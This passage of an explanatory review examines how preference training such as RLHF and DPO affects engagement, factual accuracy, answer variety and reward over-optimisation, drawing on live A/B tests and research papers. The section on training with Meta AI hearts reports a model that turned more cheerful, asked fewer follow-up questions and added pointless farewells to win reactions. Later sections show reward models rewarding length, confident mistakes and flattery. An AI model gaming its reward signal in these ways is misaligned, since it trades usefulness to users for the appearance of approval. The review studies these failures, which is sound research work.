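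Two smaller A/B tests isolated parts of the training by starting from the same model each time. The first compared reinforcement learning on prompts from the latest model's conversations with the same training on older prompts. The newer prompts raised depth by 10.6% and breadth by 1.6%. The second replaced a version of DPO that trains on newly generated answers with GRPO, which uses the scores of a whole group of answers instead of just a winner and a loser. This raised breadth by 1.5%. These results are good evidence that the details of preference training affect how much people use a product, but neither test removed preference training, so its total contribution is unknown.

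A week is also a short time to measure habits, and users may find a new personality interesting partly because it is new. Total engagement per user grew over the nine months after launch, but Nie and colleagues note that the model updates weren't the only cause.

### Fewer repeat searches

Users are sometimes more active because an answer failed, as when someone searches for a train time and has to search again. Repeat searches are therefore a more direct measure of relevance than clicks or messages.

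In *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences*, Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested a model called SearchLLM on RedNote (Xiaohongshu), a Chinese social platform whose AI search retrieves posts and web pages and writes an answer from them. They compared SearchLLM with the supervised model they had trained it from, and assigned 10% of live traffic to each.

Repeat searches, in which a user rewords the query right after seeing the result, fell by 2.81%. "Valid consumption", the share of sessions in which people spent more than five seconds on the answer, rose by 1.03%. Fewer people scrolled past within a second and a half. All three changes were statistically significant. If 20% of searches had previously led to a repeat, 19.4% would now, or about six fewer per 1,000.

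One of the researchers' examples shows how a more relevant answer could have this effect. In January 2026, a user asked when they could listen to a song for free. The supervised model gave instructions for hearing the song's radio premiere, which had taken place the previous August. SearchLLM accounted for the premiere being over and suggested video sites and music services, which would probably have saved the user from searching again.

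The same measures could miss a serious factual error. Another user asked about strange bumps on a succulent. Both models diagnosed anthracnose, a fungal disease, but the supervised model called it bacterial and recommended antibiotics. A user who believed that answer could have read it carefully and had no reason to search again. Wu and colleagues partly covered this gap by having people check a sample of answers each day for severe errors, which remained rare.

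### What SearchLLM learned from

SearchLLM's reward came from simple rules and LLM judges. The researchers calibrated the judges on 40,000 examples in which experts either marked an answer as meeting a particular standard or picked the better of two answers. Some experts saw only the question and the answer, as a user would. Others also saw the judge's reasoning and the cited evidence, which could help them catch plausible but made-up claims. Senior experts settled disagreements between the groups.

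The reward combined two kinds of criteria. Nine covered basic requirements, such as avoiding invented facts, contradictions and broken formatting. Others covered usefulness, such as whether the answer addressed the question, put the main point first and avoided repetition. With every score between 0 and 1, the formula was roughly

reward = (geometric mean of the basic scores) × (weighted average of the usefulness scores)

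The geometric mean of nine scores is the ninth root of their product, so one very low score lowers it sharply. The researchers added a small constant to keep a single zero from reducing the whole reward to zero. With their setting, an answer that completely fails one basic requirement and fully meets the other eight keeps about 60% of its reward. This penalty is heavy, but less strict than the researchers' phrase "hard constraints" suggests. A very useful answer with one invented fact could still score higher than an accurate but unhelpful one.

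On 2,800 new pairs of answers, the combined scores agreed with the experts' overall choice about 86% of the time. The experts' comparisons therefore influenced the reward, but so did their pass-or-fail labels, the rules and the weights they gave each criterion. The live result supports training on a careful, itemised definition of a good answer, but it can't show how much comparisons alone would have improved the output.

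Wu and colleagues did train a version with DPO, but tested it only offline. It scored higher than the supervised model on all seven groups of criteria, but lower than SearchLLM on most of them. The scores came from the reward system they had used to train SearchLLM, which gave SearchLLM an advantage over DPO. Experts also preferred SearchLLM's answers in a blind comparison on 1,000 queries.

### Training on hearts

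Users of Meta's general chatbot, Meta AI, can press on a reply and add a heart. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict these "love" reactions and used its predictions as an extra reward. The user sees one reply and either reacts or doesn't, so a heart doesn't compare two replies. Only about one message in a thousand gets a heart, and we can infer very little about a reply from the lack of one.

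Han and colleagues trained three versions of an instruction-tuned Llama 3 model. All three were trained with a safety reward and a helpfulness reward based on annotators' comparisons, and they differed only in the weight given to predicted hearts. The researchers then randomly assigned users to the versions and recorded at least a million prompts for each. This design isolates the effect of weighting hearts, but it doesn't include a version without preference training.

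| Weight on hearts | Hearts per million replies (approximate) | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1,000 | – | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | 1,097 (+9.7%) | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | 1,280 (+28%) | −16% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase is much larger in percentage terms than the effects in the search and ad tests, but it amounts to 28 more hearts per 100,000 replies. The 9.7% increase is barely significant, with a plausible range from 0.7% to 19%. Han and colleagues calculated these ranges as if every prompt were independent. One user can leave many hearts, so the real ranges are wider, and the 9.7% gain might be due to chance. The 28% gain is much harder to attribute to chance.

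Users' reactions differed from raters' preferences: the versions that got more hearts received lower helpfulness scores from a reward model that predicts annotators' choices. Those scores don't prove that the replies became less useful to the people who received them, but other changes suggest that the replies became more pleasant without becoming better. The replies became more cheerful, while their length hardly changed. Both heart-trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship.

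The version with the most weight on hearts also learned to say goodbye for no reason. People often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so replies containing "bye" had been twice as likely as the average reply to receive one. In one exchange, the model repeatedly said farewell to a user who was typing gibberish. Farewells rose from 0.7% to 2.8% of replies, which would raise the total number of hearts by only about 2% if they remained twice as likely to get one. That is too little to account for most of the gain, and the cheerful tone probably contributed more.

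Nie and colleagues found a similar problem with thumbs-ups, which users also tended to give near the end of a conversation, when thanks and flattery are common. This was one reason they kept predictions of user behaviour out of the reward for reinforcement learning.

Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because they were associated with people coming back. In their data, users whose rate of hearts on the first day was 10 percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of still using Meta AI in the second week. This correlation may arise because people who already like the chatbot both leave hearts and return. Even if hearts caused people to return, the effect of the 28% gain would be tiny. If the rate refers to the share of replies that got a heart, the gain raised it by only 0.028 percentage points, which would increase the odds of returning by about 0.02%.

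### Do offline scores predict live results?

Live tests are slow and expose users to models that may be worse, so developers want offline scores that predict the results. The studies of reward models described earlier compared such scores with benchmarks or votes on Chatbot Arena, whereas Han and colleagues compared theirs with live user behaviour. They used the heart predictor to score replies from ten earlier models to the same 10,000 prompts. The models' average scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes in hearts seen in A/B tests.

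With ten models, the plausible range for that correlation is about 0.80 to 0.99, which is still strong. But the predictor had an easy task, since the researchers had trained it to predict the same behaviour that they measured. They also hadn't trained any of the ten models to attract hearts. A score is more reliable when nobody has optimised for it, so the result supports using the predictor to check new models more than it supports training models to score well on it.

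CharacterFlywheel reports less encouraging results. Across its eight public releases, the correlation between the reward model's win rate on users' conversations and the change in live engagement was about 0.5 for breadth and 0.1 for depth. Eight releases are too few for a precise estimate, and new image features affected engagement in ways a text score might miss. Still, the reward model's prediction was further removed from the live outcome. It predicted which single reply an annotator would find more engaging, while the live test measured how a different person used the product over a week. The developers had also trained the new versions to score well on the reward model.

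Reward models can also go out of date quickly. Nie and colleagues trained one on comparisons collected up to September 2024 and tested it on three later batches from annotators' live chats. It predicted the annotators' choices 50% to 51% of the time, no better than guessing. Adding newer comparisons to the training data raised accuracy on the corresponding batches to 63% to 67%. An offline score that predicted one release's results well may therefore predict the next release's poorly.

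However, a small offline advantage can be enough to improve results with live users. AdLlama's reward model ranked only 57% of pairs correctly, yet training with it increased clicks. Before CharacterFlywheel's public launch, annotators preferred versions 2, 3 and 4 to their predecessors only 50% to 51% of the time. Engagement depth still rose by 2% to 3% in small live tests, although the result for version 4 was within the margin of error.

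Developers who check scores against old tests can choose the one that happens to fit. *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* (2026) sets out a stricter method, in which developers fix each prediction before the experiment begins and then check whether the offline and live results support the same decision, given the uncertainty in both. The study applies this method to 489 comparisons from 27 experiments on a deployed assistant.

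### Other live tests and the missing failures

Other randomised tests also report small gains, but they are weaker evidence about preference training. *real time rl for composer* describes how Cursor, which makes a code editor, trained its coding model on users' interactions. In an A/B test, the model's edits were 2.28% more likely to remain in the code, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups. Both measures are closer to usefulness than a heart is. But the new version was also 10.3% faster, which might have pleased users by itself, and this training didn't use comparisons.

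*The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) tested AI-written explanations of why a streaming service had recommended a title. The researchers used LLM judges aligned with human judgments to control the quality of the explanations. Over five weeks and tens of millions of members, sessions in which someone found something to watch rose by 0.3%, and viewing of unfamiliar titles rose by 0.2%. Because the control group saw no explanations, the test shows that having them helped slightly, but not whether aligning the judges made them more helpful. The researchers warn that good scores from a judge are necessary but not sufficient for users to benefit.

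Preference training made a customer support model less accurate in an offline test. *Learning Selective LLM Autonomy from Copilot Feedback in Enterprise Customer Support Workflows* (2026) describes a model trained to predict the next action in a support case. It was right 76% of the time after supervised training alone, but adding DPO reduced this to 70%, and a related method reduced it to 69%. The drop may come from DPO's tendency to make even the preferred answer less likely. The live tests compared the system with human operators and with a rule-based chatbot, so they didn't measure the effect of adding preferences.

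Developers have little reason to try a model on customers after a drop like that, so live tests tend to include only preference-trained models that already did well offline. Companies can then choose which of those tests to publish. Both kinds of selection make preference training look more reliable than it is. Among the four main deployments, only CharacterFlywheel's results include a release that failed with users.

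## Which parts of quality and relevance improve, and which do not?

Preference training most reliably improves how well a model follows instructions. It also makes answers more accurate if someone fact-checks them before choosing between them, but ordinary raters miss most factual errors. People voting on search answers favour those with more citations, even when the citations are irrelevant. Preference training also tends to reduce variety, which mainly matters to users who want several ideas rather than one answer.

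### Doing what was asked

InstructGPT followed instructions more often than GPT-3, and after DPO, Tülu 3 followed more of the instructions that a program checked. But users also make requests that the training prompts didn't cover, so the improvement has to carry over to those. *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023; not the Kirk who led PRISM-X) tested this by comparing supervised and RLHF versions of a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on three sets of instructions. The first resembled the training prompts, the second came from other public datasets, and the third contained requests with several steps that often built on one another.

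The RLHF version did better than the supervised version on all three tests, and its performance held up much better on the multi-step requests. When models trained to summarise Reddit posts were given news articles, quality fell by about the same amount for the supervised and RLHF versions, so the evidence that RLHF carries over better to new tasks comes mainly from the multi-step test. GPT-4 judged all the answers, and its overall choices may partly reflect style.

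Raters are also good at noticing when an answer is off topic. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) included answers that a model had written for a different request. Crowdworkers rated these below the genuine answer more than 97% of the time. This is an easy test of relevance, but it shows that the raters were paying attention, which makes their record on factual errors more worrying.

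### Raters trust confident mistakes

Hosking and colleagues had one group of crowdworkers score 900 answers for overall quality and another group mark ten kinds of error in the same answers. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall score most, while factual errors and misrepresentations of the source text lowered it much less. These estimates cover only the errors that the second group noticed, so they can't show how much the missed errors would have lowered the score if raters had noticed them.

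To find out what raters missed, the researchers varied how confident the answers sounded by instructing five models to respond either "in a cautious, defensive and uncertain way" or "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively". Crowdworkers saw the answers but not the instruction. The researchers then checked a sample themselves.

| Hidden instruction | Factually wrong, according to crowdworkers | Factually wrong, according to the researchers |
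| --- | --- | --- |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The assertive answers contained the most errors and the cautious answers the fewest, but the crowdworkers found the reverse. The cautious answers were probably more accurate because they were shorter and made fewer claims. These figures exclude refusals, which became much more common under the cautious instruction.

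The researchers checked only 300 answers across five types of instruction, or about 60 of each type, so the difference between 20.3% and 24.6% could easily be due to chance. But the gap between what they and the crowdworkers found in the assertive answers is far too large to be due to chance.

The study instructed the crowdworkers to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google, but it paid them 60p per pair of answers, which gave them little reason to do so. Median pay across the study was just over £13 an hour, which implies about three minutes per pair. Professional fact-checkers in an earlier study needed about nine minutes for one short biography.

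A reward model trained on such judgments would learn to treat confidence as a sign of accuracy. Assertiveness correlated with overall quality scores at 0.68, although good answers may simply sound more assertive. Llama 2 13B Chat, which Meta trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than the other models at the same quality score. The models differed in many other ways, so this is only weak evidence that RLHF was responsible. Raters' bias toward confident answers would explain how they could prefer InstructGPT to a supervised model that invented facts half as often.

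### Comparisons built from fact checks

If raters can't spot false claims, developers can use software to choose the more accurate answer. In *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) had a model write several answers to each prompt, such as a request for a short biography of Yo-Yo Ma. GPT-3.5 split each answer into individual claims, and a smaller model checked whether Wikipedia supported them. The researchers then paired the answers, marked the one with the larger share of supported claims as preferred, and trained on these pairs with DPO.

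They also tried a version that needed no reference text. It turned each claim into a question, such as what instrument Yo-Yo Ma plays, and sampled 20 answers from a language model. If most of the answers agreed, the claim counted as probably true. This works because models tend to give more consistent answers about facts they have learned, but it misses mistakes that the model makes every time.

The table shows the average number of right and wrong facts in answers from versions of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters.

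| Version | Biographies, right | Biographies, wrong | Medical answers, right | Medical answers, wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Supervised | 12.2 | 5.2 | 11.8 | 6.8 |
| Llama 2 Chat (general RLHF) | 19.0 | 6.4 | 9.6 | 5.5 |
| DPO on Wikipedia checks | 17.1 | 2.0 | 12.5 | 3.5 |
| DPO on the model's confidence | 11.3 | 2.1 | 11.4 | 4.8 |

Training a model to favor answers that were more accurate when checked against Wikipedia cut the errors in its biographies by more than half and increased the number of correct facts. The supervised model was trained to imitate all of the same answers, accurate or not, so the difference between the two comes from the information about which answers were more accurate. Supervised training on only the most accurate answers might have achieved some of the same improvement.

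The Wikipedia checker both chose the training pairs and scored these results, so the model might have learned to exploit its mistakes. Tian and colleagues therefore paid people to check answers from models based on the original LLaMA. In these human checks, accuracy rose from 58% to 85% for biographies and from 66% to 84% for medical answers, so most of the gain was real. The trained models also wrote less conversationally, and some biographies gave accurate facts out of chronological order. Users might well like such answers less even though they are more accurate.

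Scoring answers by the share of their claims that are correct also rewards leaving out information. An answer with three correct claims and no wrong ones scores 100%, while one with 17 correct claims and two wrong ones scores 89%, even though the second might be much more useful. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) describes how DPO can raise this score by training models to give much shorter answers, because the more factual answer in each pair also tends to be the shorter one.

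A preferred answer may also contain false sentences, and ordinary DPO makes those more likely along with the rest of the answer. *Mask-DPO* (2025) uses a sentence-by-sentence checker to avoid this. The model learns only from the correct sentences in preferred answers and the incorrect ones in rejected answers.

Two methods try to improve the preference labels. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (2026) starts from ordinary preference data and uses a true-or-false label on each answer to correct pairs where preference and accuracy conflict. This would let a model learn from what raters judge well without also learning their mistakes. *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics* (2026) builds its pairs from several automatic checks instead of one, so that training depends less on any single check's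 errors.

### More citations, more votes

Citations should make it easier for users to catch false claims, since anyone can open the link. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) studied whether people prefer answers whose citations support them. The researchers collected 24,069 conversations and 12,652 votes on 13 models over seven weeks, using a section of Chatbot Arena for models with web search. The 11,650 users came from 136 countries, and only about a fifth of their prompts asked for a simple fact.

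The researchers added terms for features of the answers to the Bradley–Terry formula, as Arena does for style. Answers with more citations tended to win (weight 0.21), as did longer ones (0.33). A language model then checked whether each cited page in about 800 conversations supported the claim beside it.

| Type of citation | Weight in the vote |
| --- | --- |
| Supports the claim | 0.29 |
| Irrelevant to the claim | 0.27 |
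| Contradicts the claim | No significant effect |

If two answers were otherwise evenly matched, one extra unit of either supporting or irrelevant citations, on the study's normalised scale, would raise an answer's chance of winning to about 57%. Users apparently favour answers that look well supported, much like the crowdworkers who preferred Anthropic's early models when the models invented web addresses.

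These are correlations, so the citations themselves may not be why users voted for those answers. An answer with many loosely related sources may also cover more of the topic, which users might like for good reasons. Answers that cited Wikipedia did slightly worse, perhaps because its articles are broad and don't suit questions about recent events.

Users notice some of what search adds. Miroyan and colleagues also tested Gemini 2.5 Pro with and without web search on the general Chatbot Arena, and hid the citations. The two versions did about equally well overall, but users preferred the one with search for factual questions, presumably because its information was more precise or more recent.

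*Search Arena* compares finished models and doesn't test preference training. But training on these votes would reward a model for adding irrelevant links nearly as much as for adding relevant ones. Scoring invented facts separately, as SearchLLM's developers did, reduces this risk.

### Preference training reduces variety

Kirk and colleagues also measured how much a model's answers to the same prompt differ. They had each model write 16 summaries of each of 500 Reddit posts, then compared the summaries' wording and meaning. The RLHF model's summaries were much more alike in both wording and meaning than the supervised model's. A third measure, which counted how often the summaries contradicted one another, showed no meaningful difference between the models.

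This loss of variety is often called mode collapse, because the model's answers collapse towards the most likely one (the mode). It may even be welcome for summaries, since a user needs only one and wants it to be reliable. The researchers found no meaningful difference in variety for general instructions, but they suspected their measures worked poorly on longer answers.

Open-ended requests are a better test. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) took 100 requests from a set of 26,070 real ones with many possible good answers, and had each of 25 models answer every request 50 times. They measured the similarity of answers on a scale where 1 means practically the same meaning. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to a request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were also alike, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. Two models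 from the Qwen family wrote an identical motto for a self-help page.

Answers to unrelated requests had a similarity of between 0.1 and 0.2, far below these numbers. Some of that gap is expected, because fifty descriptions of the same phone case will always have a lot in common, whoever writes them. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) argues that much of the measured similarity comes from answering the same prompt. It also rejects the original paper's best-known example, in which metaphors about time supposedly fell into two clusters. Some of the effect remained under a stricter comparison, and the paper leaves open whether the hivemind is real.

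*Artificial Hivemind* doesn't isolate preference training either. That requires following a single model through its training stages, as *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) did with the 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3. Each version continued poems, and variety was scored as 100% minus the average similarity. The pretrained model scored 45.4%, the supervised version 20.8% and the version after DPO 10.8%.

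Supervised training accounts for about 70% of the total loss of variety, and DPO then halved the variety that remained. Some of the loss during supervised training may be harmless, because a pretrained model can score well on variety by going off topic.

### How a slight taste for the familiar becomes the same joke

Zhang and colleagues blame part of the loss on typicality bias, a tendency to prefer familiar-sounding text. They took 6,874 pairs of answers that people had rated equally correct and used a pretrained model's probabilities to measure how typical each answer was. People tended to rate the more typical answer as more helpful, and the result held with two different pretrained models.

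Equally correct answers can still differ in usefulness. Familiar wording can be easier to read, so some of what the researchers call bias may be a sensible preference for clarity. Whether or not the preference is sensible, it has the same effect on variety.

They model the bias by adding a term to an answer's score:

score = true usefulness + α · log π₀(y | x)

Here π₀ is the starting model's probability for the answer, and α is the strength of the taste for typical text. If several answers are equally useful, the exact solution to the RLHF objective gives each one a probability proportional to

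π₀(y | x)^γ, where γ = 1 + α / β

and β is the strength of the KL penalty. Any α above zero makes γ greater than 1, which makes likely answers more likely and unlikely ones rarer.

Suppose a model knows nine equally funny jokes about coffee. It tells the most familiar one 20% of the time and each of the other eight 10% of the time. With α = 0.5, the familiar joke scores 0.35 higher than any other, so raters would choose it in 59% of comparisons. With β = 0.1, γ is 6. The familiar joke was twice as likely as each of the others, and it is now 2⁶ = 64 times as likely. Its share of the answers becomes

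64 / (64 + 8) = 89%

The value of α here is only an illustration. The researchers estimated weights of 0.57 and 0.65, but they measured typicality as an average per token and helpfulness on a rating scale, so those weights don't apply directly to a calculation about whole jokes.

According to the formula, a stronger KL penalty should preserve more variety. With β = 1, the familiar joke's share would be only 26%. But when Kirk and colleagues strengthened the penalty in their summarization experiment, variety fell further and the summaries got worse. Typicality bias is a plausible cause of mode collapse, but this result suggests the formula leaves out something important about training in practice.

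### When would a user notice?

All nine coffee jokes in this example are equally funny, so someone who asks for one loses nothing. Someone who asks ten separate times would hear about six different jokes from the original model and only two from the trained one. A rater who compares one answer from each model can't detect this difference in variety, so a model can have a high win rate and still be frustrating for brainstorming.

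Zhang and colleagues illustrate the loss of variety by asking a model several times for a story beginning "Without a goodbye". In all three printed examples, a woman called Elara vanishes, leaving one side of the bed cold. Any one would be an acceptable opening, but a writer looking for several ideas would get only one idea.

Users cannot see other losses by looking only at their own output. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Doshi and Hauser in which AI help improved the ratings of individual stories but made the stories more alike. Each writer might be satisfied, but an editor reading all the stories would notice the similarity.

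### Getting the variety back

The simplest remedy is to ask for several answers at once. The model's earlier answers are then part of its input when it writes the next one, so it is less likely to repeat their ideas. In Zhang and colleagues' method, verbalized sampling, the user asks for several answers (five, for example) and an estimated probability for each. In their creative writing tests, this produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much variety as asking for one answer at a time. With the Tülu 3 model from the end of the DPO stage, it raised the variety of poems from 10.8% to about 30%.

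The researchers also had people rate how different pairs of answers were, from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

| Task | One answer at a time | A list of five | Five with probabilities |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |

For jokes, just asking for a list achieves more than 90% of the improvement. The probabilities seem to matter more for poems and stories. Asking for several answers at once can somewhat lower their quality, as judged by a language model, though less so with larger models.

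*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found less benefit from asking for probabilities. On simple questions with many correct answers, GPT-4o covered 93% of the possible answers within 100 attempts when simply asked for a long list, compared with 78% using the original verbalized sampling prompt. The gap was smaller for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, at 92% and 89%. It therefore makes sense for a user who wants more ideas to ask for a list first and add probabilities only if the results are still too similar.

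Developers can also change the training so that users don't need special prompts. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes several such methods. DivPO favours answers that are both good and rare when it builds preference pairs, CRPO adds rewards for novelty and surprise, and Spectrum Tuning trains the model on many different valid answers to the same request. Simply collecting more comparisons is unlikely to help, because people who prefer familiar text will keep choosing it.

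## Why can more training on a preference signal make answers worse?

Training can turn a small bias in the preferences into a large one, as the loss of variety shows. A reward model only approximates what people like, and training favors whatever answers it scores highly, including those it overrates. Answers improve at first, but after a certain point the scores keep rising while the answers get worse. More comparisons can delay that point, but they don't help much if the people choosing share a bias, such as a preference for answers that are long or agree with them.

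### How a search for high scores finds mistakes

A reward model learns from a limited number of comparisons, so it overrates some answers and underrates others. InstructGPT's reward models predicted only about 72% of the choices made by the raters who supplied their training data. An answer can score very highly because it is excellent or because the reward model overrates it. Training pushes the language model toward high-scoring answers, so longer training produces more of both kinds.

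Random errors alone would waste some of this effort without making answers worse. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, consider a score that equals true quality plus an independent error, both following a bell curve. In that case

expected gain in quality = gain in score × V(quality) / [V(quality) + V(error)]

where V is the variance, a measure of spread. If quality and error vary equally, an answer that scores 2 points above average is on average only 1 point better. Half the gain is an illusion, but a higher score still means a better answer.

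Quality falls only if the reward model's errors grow as the language model changes. Suppose raters compared medical answers of 50 to 200 words, and the longer ones were usually better because they mentioned the risks. The reward model learns to give longer answers higher scores. Training then produces 1,000-word answers, a length no rater has judged, and the reward model scores them even higher, although the risks are now hard to find in the text. Gao and colleagues saw models trained on data like InstructGPT's write very long answers when short ones would have been better.

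### Quality rises, then falls

Finding the point where quality starts to fall would take a huge number of human judgments, so Gao and colleagues simulated the raters with a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project. They trained smaller reward models on its comparisons of answers, optimised answers against a small model, and treated the large model's scores as true quality.

They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-n sampling, in which a language model writes n answers and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. They measured how far the results had moved from the starting model by d, the square root of the KL divergence. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, so choosing from 1,000 answers gives a d of about 2.4. These formulas fitted the results:

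best-of-n: true quality = d(a − b · d)

reinforcement learning: true quality = d(a − b · log d)

Quality starts at zero, *a* controls how fast it rises, and *b* controls how much the reward model's errors lower it. The table uses made-up constants to show the shape of each curve.

| Distance d | Best-of-n (a = 1, b = 0.1) | Reinforcement learning (a = 1, b = 0.4) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
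| 3 | 2.1 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 1.8 |
| 8 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 0.0 | 0.8 |

With these constants, best-of-n peaks at 2.5 when d = 5, falls to 1.6 at d = 8 and loses the whole gain by d = 10. Nobody could reach the peak in practice, since d = 5 would require about 200 billion answers per prompt. But Gao and colleagues chose the formula using results for up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

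Larger reward models and more comparisons led to better answers. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than guessing. Using four times as many comparisons helped substantially, but training four times on the same comparisons didn't help. A larger language model started out better and gained less, but its quality peaked at almost the same distance from its starting point.

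### Do the curves hold outside the simulation?

The "true" quality in these experiments was the score from a large reward model trained on raters' choices, so the curves show only the gap between a small reward model and that large one. They don't measure the gap between what raters choose and what users need. That second gap could make answers worse even if a reward model predicted raters' choices perfectly.

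There is some evidence of the same problem when people judge the answers. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) cite two cases in *A Long Way to Go*. Stiennon and colleagues got badly distorted summaries when they over-optimised a reward model, and in a later project, AlpacaFarm, human preference for the answers fell once the reward passed a certain level. CharacterFlywheel's version 12 may be an example from a live product, since it did best on its reward model but lowered the depth of engagement.

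DPO has the same problem, although it uses no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning formula also fits DPO and similar methods when GPT-4's choices are used as a proxy for true quality. A quadratic curve in d fitted about as well, so the exact formula matters less than the finding that quality rises and then falls.

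Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the curves depend on the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. In a simplified model where the quality of possible answers follows a bell curve, they prove that

largest possible gain ≤ σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Here σ is the standard deviation of quality, K is the limit on the KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all possible answers that suit a given prompt. The smaller of the two terms sets the limit. Moving further from the starting model therefore doesn't help once K exceeds what the comparisons can support, nor does collecting more comparisons if K is too small for the model to use them.

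Because of the logarithm, extra comparisons bring rapidly diminishing returns. With p = 1 and no limit on K, going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises the maximum gain from about 4.2σ to 5.2σ. Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, using a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of people. For the smallest reward model they trained, the rule explained 99.2% of the variation in peak quality, but a plain logarithm explained 99.0%. Under either formula, a developer with few comparisons should stop early. The experiments used best-of-n and an idealised version of reinforcement learning, so this advice still needs testing on models actually trained with reinforcement learning.

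### Stopping earlier and raising the peak

A stronger KL penalty is the standard protection against over-optimisation. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, it worked like stopping training early. At the same distance from the starting model, models trained with the penalty scored higher on the small reward model but no higher on the large one. The penalty can therefore prevent a decline without improving the best achievable answers, though the researchers warned that this result might depend on their training settings.

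Fresh comparisons on the model's current answers could raise the peak itself. If a developer splits the same total distance into k rounds and trains a new reward model for each, Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning predicts an extra gain of

b · d · log k

With the constants in the table and d = 5, four rounds would add about 2.8 to the original 1.8. This assumes that a and b stay the same in every round, which Gao and colleagues didn't test. Bai and colleagues' experiment with fresh comparisons supports the general idea, but new comparisons can correct only the errors that people notice.

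Developers can also train several reward models and use the average or lowest score, so that one model's mistake has less influence. Aouad and colleagues cite several studies in which this kind of method helped, including one by Eisenstein and colleagues (2023), who concluded that it reduces the exploitation of errors but doesn't eliminate it. Some exploitation probably remains because reward models trained on the same choices share any bias in those choices.

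### How a mild taste for length becomes a strong one

Singhal and colleagues measured how much of the improvement in reward came from longer answers. They used PPO to train 7-billion-parameter Llama models on three preference datasets. The first contained human choices from WebGPT, a question-answering project, and the second was based on upvotes on the technical site Stack Exchange. The third came from RLCD, a method that prompts a language model to write a better and a worse answer.

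Comparing rewards before and after training within groups of answers of similar length separated the effect of length from other effects. Any gain that disappeared in this comparison came from writing longer answers.

| Dataset | Longer answer preferred in the data | Correlation between length and reward | Average tokens before and after training | Reward gain due to length |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
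| WebGPT | 56% | 0.72 | 100 → 230 | 98% |
| Stack Exchange | 60% | 0.55 | 203 → 257 | 47% |
| RLCD | 63% | 0.67 | 59 → 94 | 73% |

The WebGPT raters chose the longer answer only 56% of the time, yet the reward model's scores depended heavily on length, and training more than doubled the length of answers. Singhal and colleagues found that the reward models learned little from most pairs. The models made confident predictions mainly on pairs where length was a good guide to the raters' choice, and when a confident prediction was wrong, the model had usually scored the longer answer higher.

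The 98% is a rough estimate because few WebGPT answers from before and after training were similar in length. With a stronger KL penalty, which produced more overlap in length, the figure was 85%.

The researchers then replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded only closeness to a target length. On WebGPT, LLM judges preferred the resulting answers to the supervised model's 56% of the time, against 58% for normal preference training. On the other two datasets, the length formula did slightly better than the reward model. The reward models appeared to add little over the formula, but length alone did not explain the gains. Picking the longest of eight supervised answers won only 48% of comparisons on WebGPT, even though those answers were longer than the ones trained for length, so the training must have changed the content too. The researchers suspect that the KL penalty discouraged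 repetition, so the model had to add description to make its answers longer.

### Making answers shorter again

Length-adjusted scoring corrects the measurement but doesn't shorten the model's answers. Singhal and colleagues tried several ways to correct the training itself, and none of them worked on all three datasets. Subtracting a length penalty from the reward made training fail on WebGPT and Stack Exchange. On RLCD, it cut the average answer from 94 tokens to 72, but judges preferred the shorter answers to those from normal training only 44% of the time. Tripling the KL penalty nearly halved the length of WebGPT answers, which won 45% of comparisons.

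Those losses may overstate the drop in quality, because LLM judges favour long answers too. Still, they are some evidence that part of the extra text was useful, or at least that judges thought so.

Changing the preference data worked better in some cases. The researchers removed pairs until longer and shorter answers won equally often. On Stack Exchange, this shortened the average answer from 257 tokens to 148, and judges preferred the new answers to those from normal training 57% of the time. But on WebGPT, the balanced data left the reward model barely better than guessing, and on RLCD, the reward model's scores still depended strongly on length.

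Another approach added pairs in which the rejected answer came from a different prompt, so that relevance predicted the choice but length didn't. On WebGPT, this halved the reward model's correlation with length without reducing its accuracy. The trained model's answers shrank from 230 tokens to 139 and won 49% of comparisons, which suggests little loss of quality.

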